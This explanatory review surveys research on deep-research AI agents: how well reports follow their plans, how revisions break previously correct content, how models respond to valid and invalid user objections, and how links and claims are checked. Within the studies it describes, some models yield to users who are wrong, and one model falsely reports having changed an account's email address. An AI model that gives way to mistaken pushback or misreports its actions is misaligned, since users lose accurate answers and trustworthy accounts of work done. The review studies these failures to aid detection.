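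Even the 2-point gain may not come from revision alone. The planner kept searching between versions, so the later outlines were also based on more evidence. A fairer comparison would run the same searches with an agent that kept its first outline.

Retrieving evidence section by section had a clearer benefit. Citation accuracy was 86.7% when the writer received all the stored evidence at once and 93.4% when it retrieved only what each section needed. How well the design works still depends on the model. With Qwen3-30B, a small model, citation accuracy was only 25%, but it rose to 85.9% after the researchers trained the model on examples of the whole process.

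A flexible outline also makes it harder to check the report against the plan. Unless the agent explains its changes, a user who sees that it dropped the comparison with Dunmarch can't tell whether it was responding sensibly to missing data or made a mistake.

### How much of the plan reaches the report?

No published study appears to have measured what share of a stated plan reaches the final report. A direct test would record, for each item in the plan, whether the agent researched it, whether the report covers it, and whether the report explains any omission. In the bus example, the report answers two of the four items in full, covers two of the three cities in the ridership comparison, and never mentions other causes. ChatGPT and Gemini show users the plan, so an auditor could run this test on both.

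*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an agent's actions followed its plan. It used 117 traces from Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, an open-source agent, in which experts had marked 570 errors. Failures to follow the plan were more common than errors involving a poor plan (126, or 22%, compared with 31, or 5%), and experts rated a larger share of them high-impact (74% compared with 32%). The questions had short answers, so the study did not measure omissions from long reports.

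*MiroEval* (2026), a test by the AI company MiroMind, comes closer. It checks whether what an agent found during its research appears in the report, and whether the report's contents trace back to that research. Across 13 systems, it found a significant gap between the two. However, the check starts from the findings rather than the plan, so it would not catch an agent that planned to look for other causes of the rise in ridership but never did.

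The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* scores the research plan and the final report against the same rubric. Meituan's team first had one planner write the plan, then merged the plans of three planners, and then had a critic look for gaps in the merged plan, which the system revised once or twice.

| Plan | Criteria the plan covered | Score of the final report |
|---|---|---|
| One planner | 53.8% | 81.7 |
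| Three planners, merged | 60.5% | 85.1 |
| Merged and revised once | 63.1% | 84.3 |
| Merged and revised twice | 62.5% | 84.9 |

Merging the plans improved both the plan and the report. Revising the merged plan increased its coverage slightly but didn't improve the report's score. The two columns aren't directly comparable, partly because criteria that nobody could judge from a plan, such as writing quality, count as not covered. The team also didn't match individual items between the plan and the report, so the report could have dropped a planned item and included an unplanned one instead.

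Meituan's team traced a few items by hand. For a review of research on generative AI and jobs, the critic flagged that the plan lacked a study of programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The revised plan included the study, a researcher found that the programmers with Copilot had finished a task 55.8% faster, and the final report included the figure. But the revised plan omitted two other studies that the rubric required, and neither appeared in the report. The report was more than 121,000 characters long and scored 11.43 out of 100.

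## Experiments on correcting a report after a user objects

When a user points out an omission or a wrong figure in a report, the agent can revise it. To study these revisions, researchers score a report against a rubric, send the agent feedback, and score the new version against the same rubric. In two such experiments from 2026, agents damaged parts of their reports that nobody had complained about, and the new version was often worse than the old one.

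### One request at a time

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, describe a test called MR DRE, first released in January 2026 and updated in November. It has 266 research questions with rubrics that experts wrote. The researchers tested five agents:

- OpenAI's deep research, running on o4-mini
- Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research
- LangChain's Open Deep Research, an open-source system running mainly on GPT-4.1-mini
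- Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model from Alibaba
- DR Tulu, another open model

Each agent wrote a report and then revised it in response to one of three kinds of feedback. For content feedback, the researchers picked a criterion the report had failed to meet, and a language model playing the user turned it into a request. One request was to explain how a project called S1 showed that a small, high-quality dataset can match a much larger one. Format feedback asked for a change of structure or style, such as adding a glossary, which shouldn't affect the content. The third kind was just the sentence "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

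An LLM judge gives each criterion a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for absent, partial or complete coverage. Let sᵢ,ₜ be the score of criterion i in version t of the report, and let T be the set of criteria that the user's message asked for. Then, for criteria that describe desirable content:

incorporation rate = (number of criteria in T with sᵢ,ₜ = 1) / (number of criteria in T)

break rate = (number of criteria with sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ > 0 and sᵢ,ₜ < sᵢ,ₜ₋₁) / (number of criteria with sᵢ,ₜ₋₁ > 0)

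For format feedback, the judge decides directly whether the agent followed the request. A fall from complete to partial coverage counts as a break.

Suppose the rubric for the bus question has 20 items of equal weight, and the report fully covers 12 of them, or 60%. The councillor asks for the missing ridership figure for Dunmarch. The new version includes it but loses four of the original 12 items. The incorporation rate is 1/1, or 100%, and the break rate is 4/12, or 33%. Although the agent made the requested change, the report now covers only 12 − 4 + 1 = 9 items, or 45%. If the new version still half-covered those four items, the score would be 55%, still lower than before.

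### What the agents broke

These are the results for the first revision, as percentages. The last column shows the change in rubric coverage in percentage points, averaged over the test's three question sets.

| Agent (2025) | Incorporation: content | Incorporation: format | Break rate: content | Break rate: format | Break rate: reflection | Change in coverage after content feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
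| OpenAI | 93.6 | 98.5 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 | −5.9 |
| Perplexity | 92.6 | 85.5 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 20.5 | −10.1 |
| LangChain | 93.0 | 91.1 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 8.5 | −8.5 |
| Tongyi | 90.2 | 94.3 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 9.9 | −5.0 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3 | 94.9 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 11.4 | +0.3 |

The agents carried out more than 90% of most kinds of request. But they broke an average of 31% of the items they had previously covered after content feedback, 21% after format feedback and 13% after a request to reflect. The paper's abstract gives a range of 16% to 28%, which matches the individual agents' averages over all three kinds of feedback. That range understates the damage from content feedback, the most ordinary kind, in which a user asks for something that is missing.

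Coverage fell by less than these break rates might suggest. In one of the three question sets, each rubric has about 26 criteria, and the agents' first reports covered roughly 60% to 70% of those criteria. Completely losing 31% of the covered criteria would have lowered coverage by about 20 points, but it fell by only 3 to 12 points after content feedback. The agents must therefore have kept partial coverage of some criteria or gained coverage of others that the user hadn't requested.

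Format feedback lowered coverage for every agent, by as much as 16 points for Perplexity's. In one case, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the data company Palantir. The revision dropped a paragraph about Palantir's stock-market listing and its plans to expand beyond government work, leaving only a brief mention of the listing. A user who had asked for a change in style would have had no reason to check for missing content.

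Two of the researchers reviewed 30 items that the judge marked as broken and agreed with about 96% of its scores for the earlier and later versions. Most of the reported breaks therefore seem to be real. The review didn't include items that the judge marked as intact, so it can't show how many breaks the judge missed.

A stronger model might break fewer covered items when it revises a report. Chen and colleagues also ran OpenAI's agent on o3, and it broke 19% of covered items after content feedback and 8% after format feedback. However, they tested it on only ten questions, and coverage still fell by 11 points after content feedback.

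The agents did better when a message asked for several things at once. For example, one message about a set of restaurant ideas asked for a marketing strategy, staffing details and the contact details of design firms. As the number of requested items rose, the agents still incorporated most of them, broke less of the earlier report and gained more coverage. A possible explanation is that every revision risks damaging the report, so adding three items in one revision runs that risk once instead of three times.

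### Revised reports with fewer citations

After agents revised their reports in response to content feedback, citation faithfulness (how well cited sources support the claims) also fell by about 5 points for DR Tulu, 7 for LangChain's agent, 15 for OpenAI's and 20 for Perplexity's. (Tongyi's developers didn't train it to cite sources.) The first reports from OpenAI's agent averaged 20.6 claims that their cited sources supported. After one request for more content, the average fell to 11.4, though the total number of claims fell only from 64 to about 56.

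Perplexity's agent had the most extreme result. After the request to reflect, 68% of its revised reports contained no citations, and citation faithfulness fell by 56 to 67 points. Chen and colleagues apparently scored reports without citations as zero, so the fall mostly reflects missing citations, and the claims themselves may have been as accurate as before. But without citations, the reports would have been much harder for a user to check. After format feedback, the same agent left out all citations in 21% of its reports.

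A report can also keep its list of sources but lose in-text citations. In one example, a user asked for more about the strengths of DeepSeek's R1 model. The original report cited 34 numbered sources in the text. The new one listed 20 sources and had no citations in the revised passage.

### Later requests undo earlier ones

Chen and colleagues continued the experiment on 75 of the questions, asking for one missing item at a time until each agent had written four versions. The agents carried out about 90% of new requests but didn't always keep earlier fixes. Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of requests in the second version, but only 66% of all the requests made so far by the fourth, although the earlier messages were still in its context.

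If the councillor asked first for Dunmarch, then for the new bus routes and then for a correction to the tram figures, an agent with this record would on average include two of the three changes in the final version. Checking only the latest change wouldn't reveal that an earlier one was missing.

OpenAI's, LangChain's and DR Tulu's agents improved gradually, with their average break rate falling from 33% to 21% over the three revisions. Tongyi and Perplexity's agent improved little or got worse. The researchers also calculated the score each agent would have reached by carrying out every request and breaking nothing. By the fourth version, OpenAI's agent was 9 points below that score and Perplexity's was 26 points below. Giving agents a detailed edit plan, or handing the revision to a separate model, reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

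These results may not apply to real users. The simulated requests were clear and specific, and each addressed a real gap in the report. Actual users can be vague, contradict themselves or object to something that was right. The commercial agents are from 2025, and LangChain's agent ran on a small model, so newer products may revise more carefully.

### Feedback on how the agent did its research

Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, told the agent where its research had fallen short, which is broader feedback than asking for one missing item. They ran LangChain's agent with three different models on 50 tasks from *DRACO*.

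After each report, GPT-4.1 read a summary of which criteria the report had met and failed, looked for patterns, and wrote advice on two or three themes. It could recommend using quarterly company filings, for example, but couldn't reveal the correct figures or name the documents that contained them, so the agent had to find the evidence itself. In a separate condition, the agent received the same one-sentence request to reflect as in MR DRE.

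These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | First report | After reflection only | After one round of feedback | After two rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

One round of feedback raised scores by 8 to 15 points, but reflection made almost no difference, even though the agents did more work when asked to reflect. With DeepSeek, the average number of searches rose from 23 to 32, and the reports grew from about 5,800 words to 8,200. But the agents didn't reliably look in the right places unless they were told what was wrong.

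After reflection, GPT-4.1's reports met 158 criteria that they had previously failed, but failed 145 that they had previously met. After feedback on the research, they gained 374 and lost 166. The feedback didn't reduce the losses, but it produced enough improvements to outweigh them, which a request for a single missing item usually can't do.

The most successful example was a review of research on detecting deepfakes. The agent received feedback to look at specific detection methods, read the actual laws and find numbers for how much worse detectors perform outside the laboratory. The score rose from 50 to 79, although the agent dropped a statistic about gender-related harm from the first report.

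In Sabharwal and colleagues' study, LangChain's agent with GPT-4.1-mini lost 14.5% of the criteria it had previously met, compared with a break rate of 38.6% after content feedback in MR DRE. The two studies used different tasks and scoring. MR DRE counts a fall from complete to partial coverage as a break, while DRACO has no partial scores. Sabharwal and colleagues also told the agent to keep any still-valid content from its previous report. They gave this instruction for every revision, so their study doesn't show how much it helped.

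The size of the improvement also depends on unusually well-informed feedback. The model that wrote the feedback had seen an expert rubric and knew which criteria the report had failed, information that a user who needs the report is unlikely to have.

A second round of feedback clearly helped only DeepSeek, which gained another 4 points. GPT-4.1-mini gained about 1 point and GPT-4.1 lost 5. The GPT-4.1 reports that improved in this round had averaged 45 beforehand, while those that got worse had averaged 66. Sabharwal and colleagues explain that a good report has less to gain from a rewrite and more to lose. Chance probably contributed too, since reports that happened to score unusually well in one round would tend to score lower in the next.

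### Rewriting from scratch

When a user corrects a report, LangChain's agent plans, searches and writes the whole report again instead of changing the relevant passage as a human editor would. Its instructions for the new report include the old report and the user's feedback. According to Sabharwal and colleagues, OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents also have no built-in mechanism for revising a report.

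Sabharwal and colleagues compared the second and third versions of each report to see how much survived:

| Model | Cited links kept | Five-word sequences kept | Previously met criteria lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0% | 1.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2% | 6.6% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.0% | 26.7% | 9.0% |

The models that kept more of the old report failed fewer of the criteria it had met. GPT-4.1 kept almost none of the old report's wording and only about a quarter of its links, despite the instruction to retain whatever was still valid. Rewording alone does no harm, but an agent that replaces most of the sources has to find much of its evidence again. If the councillor asks for more about Kestwick, the agent may not find the page that gives Port Ellery's ridership again, and the new report could omit that figure.

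This comparison covers only three models. DeepSeek wrote much longer reports than the other two and ran about four times as many searches, which could also have helped it retain information. For the third version, it processed about 4 million input tokens per report, compared with about 1 million for GPT-4.1. A fairer test would have one model respond to the same feedback twice, once by rewriting the report and once by editing only the affected passages.

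### Objecting to a wrong figure

Most of the feedback in these two studies is a request for missing information or better research. If the councillor instead says that the 18% is wrong, the agent has to decide whether the councillor is right and, if so, find the correct figure and change every sentence, table and conclusion that depends on the old one. MR DRE's requests can include corrections, because some of its rubrics penalise false statements, but the study doesn't report separate results for them.

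One of Sabharwal and colleagues' examples comes closer. GPT-4.1 had to analyse the finances of CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, and compare the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. Its first report relied on annual figures from other websites and scored 14. The feedback was to use the company's quarterly filings and the full list of its debts.

The agent then found the correct operating cash flow for the first quarter of 2024, which was $892.7 million. But it reported the 2025 figure as unavailable, so it couldn't complete the calculations that needed it. It also replaced a correct net income figure with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt due in 2028 from its list. The score fell to 10.1. The researchers chose this case to show how feedback can fail, so it doesn't indicate how often agents replace correct figures with wrong ones.

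Neither study measures how well agents judge whether an objection is justified. Other experiments from 2026 measure this in language models that answer short questions. Those models couldn't search the web, but they faced the same basic decision as a research agent, which must accept valid corrections without introducing the user's mistakes into the report.

### Users who are right and users who are wrong

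Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models in October 2026 on questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics. They used only questions that a model answered consistently. A simulated user then objected and insisted on a different answer, which was wrong if the model had been right and correct if the model had been wrong. In some conversations, the user only disagreed, up to three times and more strongly each time. In others, the user also cited a textbook, without reporting what it said.

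The table shows how often five of the models adopted the user's answer, in percent:

| Model | Wrong user, disagreement only | Wrong user, cites a textbook | Right user, disagreement only | Right user, cites a textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8 | 14.0 | 39.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0 | 14.0 | 46.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3 | 97.3 | 79.1 | 92.7 |
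| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8 | 96.0 | 99.1 | 98.0 |

Llama accepted nearly every objection, so it would look like the best model here if judged only on valid corrections. The GPT-6 models were much better at telling right objections from wrong ones, but they rejected more than half of the valid corrections when the user offered no support.

Basta and colleagues separate these two qualities with a measure from signal detection theory, the study of decisions made under uncertainty. Let H be the share of right users to whom the model gives way and F the share of wrong users. The model's ability to tell them apart is:

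d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A model that gives way equally often to both kinds of user has a d′ of zero, whether it does so often or rarely. The GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 under the various kinds of pressure. DeepSeek and the three Ministral models scored below 0.9, and Llama gave way too often for a reliable estimate.

The difference determines how much a user can learn from an agent's agreement. Suppose half of a user's objections are right. At the rates for disagreement alone, the user would be right 92% of the time when GPT-6 Luna agrees (46.0 / (46.0 + 4.0)), 59% when DeepSeek-V3.2 agrees, and 50% when Llama agrees. Llama's agreement would therefore not help the user judge whether an objection is right. These percentages are rough, because the questions a model got wrong may have been harder than the ones it got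 right.

Citing a textbook made most models more likely to accept a user's objection, even when the user was wrong. The textbooks cited by wrong users didn't exist, but the models couldn't check. A deep-research agent could search for the book, though the experiment doesn't show whether it would. Repetition also swayed the GPT-6 models. When users said "No, the answer is" followed by the wrong answer up to five times, GPT-6 Luna adopted that answer in 25% of conversations. Stronger wording generally had little additional effect.

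The researchers also told models to change an answer only if the evidence supported it. This mainly made GPT-6 Luna less likely to change its answers, whether the user was right or wrong. When a wrong user claimed expertise, the share of cases in which the model gave way fell from 6.7% to 0.7%, but when the user was right, it fell from 60.8% to 31.9%.

An agent's statement that it has made a correction isn't proof either. In a separate customer-service test, Basta and colleagues asked models to change the email address on an account. In 20% of the conversations in which the user was entitled to the change, Ministral 3 8B said it had made the change when it hadn't.

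### Users who don't know the right answer

In these conversations, the user always named another answer. A person reading a report may only suspect that a figure is wrong, without knowing the correct one. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compares the two situations using small open models. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user replied "I think that's wrong" without suggesting an alternative, the model corrected 12 of its 81 wrong answers but abandoned 71 of its 119 right ones. When the user also supplied the correct answer, it corrected 65 of the 81 wrong answers.

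Stating the correct answer, without telling the model it was wrong, fixed 57 errors. Stating a plausible wrong answer in the same way turned 77 correct answers into wrong ones. A user who offers a guess along with an objection can therefore make the report less accurate. If the councillor writes, "Shouldn't that be 12%?", a model like this one may adopt the 12% even if that figure is wrong.

The results were less discouraging when models could write longer replies. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small models on multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the maximum length of the reply. With up to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points under the shorter limit, which could be chance,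 and rose by 5.7 points under the longer one. This may partly explain Tran's results, since many of the prompts in that study asked for brief answers.

Lee also gives a rule for when such a challenge helps. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. The change in accuracy is:

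Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive only if a is less than c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. The model started at 66%, so the challenge helped.

If a report contained 100 figures, 90 of them right, and the user challenged every one, an agent with Qwen3-4B's rates would fix about 4 of the 10 wrong figures and wrongly change about 12 of the 90 right ones, leaving 82 right. Challenging only the figures that look suspicious should work better, because a smaller share of them are right. The rates for a deep-research agent could be very different. A model that changes a wrong answer to a four-option question at random has a one in three chance of picking the right one, while a wrong figure in a report has many possible replacements. On the other hand, an agent can search for the correct figure instead of relying on its memory.

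### Does searching again help?

Tran tested a simple version of this by giving four small models trivia questions they had already got wrong twice, along with one sentence from a set of documents about each question. The models fixed 67% to 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the correct answer, but only 2% to 12% when it didn't. When the sentence was the top result of a standard keyword search, they fixed 22% to 27%, mostly because that sentence often lacked the answer.

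When the models had answered correctly and then received a sentence that didn't contain the answer, their accuracy also fell, from 100% to between 30% and 78%. A new search can therefore make a report worse if it turns up a page on the right topic that doesn't contain the right figure. A deep-research agent, unlike these models, can reject an unhelpful page and keep looking. But in the CME example, an agent with web access still failed to find a figure it needed and changed another that had been correct.

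A figure attached to the wrong thing can be hard to correct. If the councillor writes only that the 18% looks wrong, the agent may reopen the linked page, find 18% there, and defend its report. If the councillor instead objects that the figure includes trams, the agent can check that on the page. It would still have to find the figure for buses alone, which may be on a different page or may never have been published.

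## What users can do, and what has been tested

Researchers have tested only some of the steps users can take, and mostly on open-source systems or chatbots with web search. In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured the effect, "inferred" means the advice follows from a finding about how reports go wrong, and "vendor" means the only support comes from a company that sells an agent.

| Stage | Measure | Basis |
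|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Define each quantity, period, unit and acceptable source | Inferred |
| | State the decision that the report serves | Inferred |
| | Give more background at the start | Vendor (Perplexity) |
| | Answer the agent's clarifying questions | Tested for fit to the user's wishes, not for accuracy |
| | Edit the plan | Inferred |
| During writing | Forbid uncited information | Tested inside one system, inferred for a user's request |
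| | Write from source extracts, or replace the report writer | Tested, but only developers can do it |
| After the run | Test the links with software | Tested on chatbots with web search |
| | Run a separate checking agent | Tested |
| | Check the figures that carry the conclusion first | Inferred |
| When correcting | Send an edit plan, or use a separate reviser | Tested |
| | Send several requests together | Tested for missing items, inferred for wrong figures |
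| | Keep the old version, compare the two, and fix small errors by hand | Inferred |

### Writing the request

A vague term leaves the agent to choose a meaning, as "adoption" did in OpenAI's smartphone example. A request can specify the entity, concept, period, unit and scope of each number in advance. The councillor's question about bus fares might become:

> Which three cities have cut their standard adult single bus fare by the largest percentage since January 2022? For each, give total boardings on buses alone in the 12 months before the cut and the 12 months after it. Use the transit authority's own statistics where they exist, and mark any figure that comes from elsewhere. If the only figure covers buses and trams together, label it that way. List other changes in the same period, such as new routes. I advise a town of 60,000 people that is deciding whether to cut fares next year.

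The second sentence rules out the 18% figure, which covered trams and a single quarter. The sentence about sources counters a tendency FutureSearch noticed in 2025 to prefer a number that many pages repeat. Banning other sources outright could backfire if a transit authority publishes nothing useful, so it is safer to have the agent mark where it uses them.

The last sentence gives the agent the decision and the size of the town, which it could not have guessed. In Meituan's tests of September 2026, every agent met a larger share of the stated requirements than of the unstated ones, so stating a requirement in the request should help. The gap may overstate the benefit, because the unstated requirements may also have been harder to meet. Perplexity also observed that more context goes with better results, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

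Agents miss some stated requirements, so a precise request doesn't guarantee a precise report. But after the run, the reader can still check each figure against the definitions in the request.

### Answering the agent's questions

Some agents ask the user questions before or during the research. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They took 100 research requests from *DeepResearch Bench*, each paired with a finished report, and had a language model shorten each request by 10% to 90%. Seven models then worked on the shortened requests in LangChain's open-source system, once without asking questions and once with permission to ask them.

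An agent could question the user once while planning, up to three times while researching and once before writing, with one or two questions each time. GPT-5.1 played the user. It could see the paired report but was told to give only general guidance on preferences and priorities. The score averages five measures of how closely the agent's report matches the paired one in content, structure and coverage.

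| Model | Score without questions | Score with questions | Tasks better / worse, out of 100 | Average times it asked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 63 / 24 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 77 / 18 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 79.9 | 72 / 21 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 74 / 23 | 2.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | 75.5 | 77 / 16 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 65 / 31 | 3.1 |
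| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 65.8 | 93 / 6 | 4.6 |

The average gain was 6.39 points. Across all models, questions improved the match in 74.4% of cases and worsened it in 19.9%. Asking more often didn't reliably help more. Grok gained 8 points from about one round of questions per report, while Qwen gained less than 6 from three rounds.

Answers helped the agents most when they came early. On 30 of the tasks, Feng and colleagues let Gemini and Llama ask questions at only one stage. Asking during planning raised Gemini's score by 2.1 points and Llama's by 8.8. Asking during the research raised them by 1.6 and 4.2, although the agents could ask up to three times at that stage. Asking just before writing added less than 2 points for either model. A user who has time to answer only once is therefore better off doing so before the search starts.

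These scores measure how closely a report matches the one the user wanted, not whether its claims are true. A report that said Kestwick's ridership rose 18% would almost perfectly match an otherwise identical report that said 9%. The simulated user also had an unusually clear idea of what it wanted because it could consult the finished report. When two people answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks, the score rose from 71.3 to 76.8, slightly below the 78.4 it reached with the simulated user.

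Chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions. An agent that researches the same question twice will write two different reports, and Feng and colleagues did not measure how much the scores vary between identical runs. So an answer to a question may not have caused the damage in all of the 19.9% of cases.

The researchers had removed details from the requests, so the agents were partly asking for information that a careful user would have included. This supports writing a detailed request, though the study didn't compare that with answering an agent's questions. The estimated cost of a report with Claude also rose from $0.99 to $2.22 when it asked questions.

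### Editing the plan

ChatGPT and Gemini let users edit the research plan before the search begins. *IDRBench* comes closest to testing this control, and its results for questions asked at the planning stage suggest that guidance at this point is worthwhile. But answering the agent's questions is easier than noticing what is missing from its plan.

Users can find gaps in a plan by checking that each requirement in the request has a step that covers it. Reading only the plan is unlikely to reveal a gap, because every step may fit the request, as nearly all of Gemini's did in Zhan and colleagues' study. For the bus question, the councillor might find that no step covers other causes of the rise in ridership, and add one. The councillor could also ask for searches in languages other than English, since the agent may otherwise miss a fare cut like the one on the Polish municipal website.

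The report can still omit a step that was in the plan. Users who save a copy of the plan can compare it with the report, which should reveal an omission such as Dunmarch's ridership.

### Changing how the agent writes

Hirsch and colleagues used their traces of AI-Q to choose two changes, then tested each separately on 50 questions. The first added a line to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The second replaced the researchers' notes in the orchestrator's input with extracts from the pages those notes cited, because the traces had shown that the extracts were far more reliable.

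| Version of AI-Q (2026) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With the extra instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| With extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

Citation precision measures how well the citations a report contains support its sentences. Each change raised recall by about 5 points without a noticeable loss of quality. However, each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be considerably smaller or larger. The unmodified system's recall was 58.7% on the 20 questions in the earlier part of the study and 64.5% on these 50, so the choice of questions affected recall as much as either change did.

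Even with the extra instruction, about 30% of the sentences that needed a citation lacked a supporting one. The orchestrator's share of the final errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researchers' share rose to 23.0%. Because the total number of errors also fell, the researchers' larger share does not mean that they got worse. The shift is consistent with the earlier suspicion that the orchestrator's missing citations had hidden some of the errors in the notes.

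Anyone can type a similar instruction into a request, but the experiment does not show that this works. Hirsch and colleagues put theirs where the orchestrator would read it directly, whereas a commercial product may pass the user's request through a planner first. The instruction may also lead an agent to add a loosely related link to a sentence rather than cut it. In AI-Q, precision rose along with recall, so this doesn't seem to have been common there.

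Only developers and users who run an open-source system can replace the notes with extracts. Other users can ask for something similar in the finished report, such as a table with the exact source sentence beside each important figure. This suggestion is an inference from the AI-Q result. Users can quickly check a quotation by searching for it on the linked page, and they should, because Rao and colleagues list invented quotations among the ways AI citations fail. They should also read the heading and footnotes around the quotation.

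Replacing the component that writes the report is a larger change. Wu's CLAIMWRITER cut hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. If 20% of a system's claims were hallucinated, that reduction would leave between 4% and 8%. The method is for people who build agents, and a better writing component cannot use evidence that the search never found.

Users can also ask for more cautious wording. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) includes such an instruction for a model that has been given all its source documents. The model must state the conditions under which a result was shown, report disagreements between documents, and not combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion than they support. For the bus report, these rules would favour "ridership rose after the cut, in the month that new routes opened" over "the cut raised ridership".

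### Testing the links

Rao and colleagues built a free program called urlhealth that applies a simpler version of their archive test to any link. It labels each link as live, dead (broken, but with an archived copy), probably hallucinated (broken, with no archived copy) or unknown. Unknown links include those to sites that block automated visitors.

The researchers gave this tool to three chatbots with web search and asked each of them 435 questions written by experts. The chatbots could test their links and replace bad ones before answering. The share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

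Those results exclude the unknown links, which made up 10% of Gemini's links and about 20% of the other two models'. In the researchers' earlier browser check of such links, 11% were dead. At that rate, the unknown links would add 1 to 2 percentage points to each model's total. In the study's detailed results, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links are also classed as dead or probably hallucinated, which does not match the 0.6%. The larger figure may include links that the model proposed and later dropped.

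The urlhealth tool works only if the model acts on the results. In a preliminary trial, the much smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed. Rao and colleagues didn't test deep-research agents, which may cite a hundred pages in one report. A user with basic programming skills can run urlhealth on a finished report from any product. Without the tool, a user can click the important links and look up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine.

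Whether a link works does not establish whether the claim it supports is true. In the audit by Haque and colleagues, the government page on Amazon's marketplace opened normally but contradicted the claim it was cited for. In another report, the link for Synopsys's $35 billion acquisition of Ansys had no archived copy and had apparently never existed, but other sources confirmed the claim, so deleting the sentence because of its dead link would have removed accurate information.

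A model repairing its own links can also replace a dead address with a live page on the same subject, which improves the link score even if the new page doesn't contain the figure. Rao and colleagues measured whether the links worked but did not check whether the pages supported the claims.

### Using another agent to check the report

*DeepFact* includes a checking agent that looks beyond the cited page. For each claim, it reads the whole report for context, plans a range of searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then checks each document using detailed questions about points the summary may have left out. If the evidence is insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again. It then gives a verdict with its reasons.

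The researchers compared it with other checkers on 621 claims from 15 deep-research reports. The table shows results with GPT-4.1. The estimates for unsupported claims are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, and assume that 41% of the test claims were unsupported, as the paper's counts imply.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it caught (estimate) | Cost per claim |
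|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, which judges from search extracts | 55.9% | 40.6% | 80% | Negligible |
| GPT Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 98.9% | 28% | $0.18 |
| *DeepFact*'s agent, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 88.2% | 78% | $1.16 |
| *DeepFact*'s agent, groups of five | 77.9% | 88.2% | 64% | $0.30 |
| *DeepFact*'s agent, groups of ten | 76.3% | 89.0% | 59% | $0.21 |

GPT Researcher accepted nearly every claim, so its approval means little. Letting it search further raised the cost to $0.28 per claim and didn't improve its accuracy. According to *DeepFact*, general research agents tend to accept a source that is merely on the right topic. A user who asks a second deep-research product whether a report is accurate may get the same unreliable approval.

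Checking claims in groups cuts the cost by about four-fifths but lowers accuracy by 7 points. Most of that loss comes from missing unsupported claims, which are what a checker is meant to catch. Upgrading the model to GPT-5 raised accuracy to 87.2% when the agent checked one claim at a time.

Suppose a report has 100 claims, five of them unsupported. At the rates for GPT-4.1, checking the claims one at a time would cost $116, and the agent would flag about four of the five unsupported claims and pass the other as supported. It would also flag about 11 of the 95 supported claims. Most of its warnings would be false alarms, but the user would have about 15 claims to examine instead of 100.

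The published accuracy may be somewhat too high. Experts wrote *DeepFact*'s initial labels, then revised them after reading arguments from several agents, including two versions of this one. This improved the labels, but it could also have moved them towards the agent's way of judging. The agent agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an older collection of scientific claims that it had no part in labelling.

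The specialists' accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing agents' verdicts and evidence. Correct verdicts led mistaken specialists to the right answer on 22.4% of the claims, while wrong verdicts misled correct specialists on 2.8%. The specialists saw the same claims again in each round, so extra time may account for part of the gain. Still, the result supports reading an agent's evidence before accepting or rejecting its verdict.

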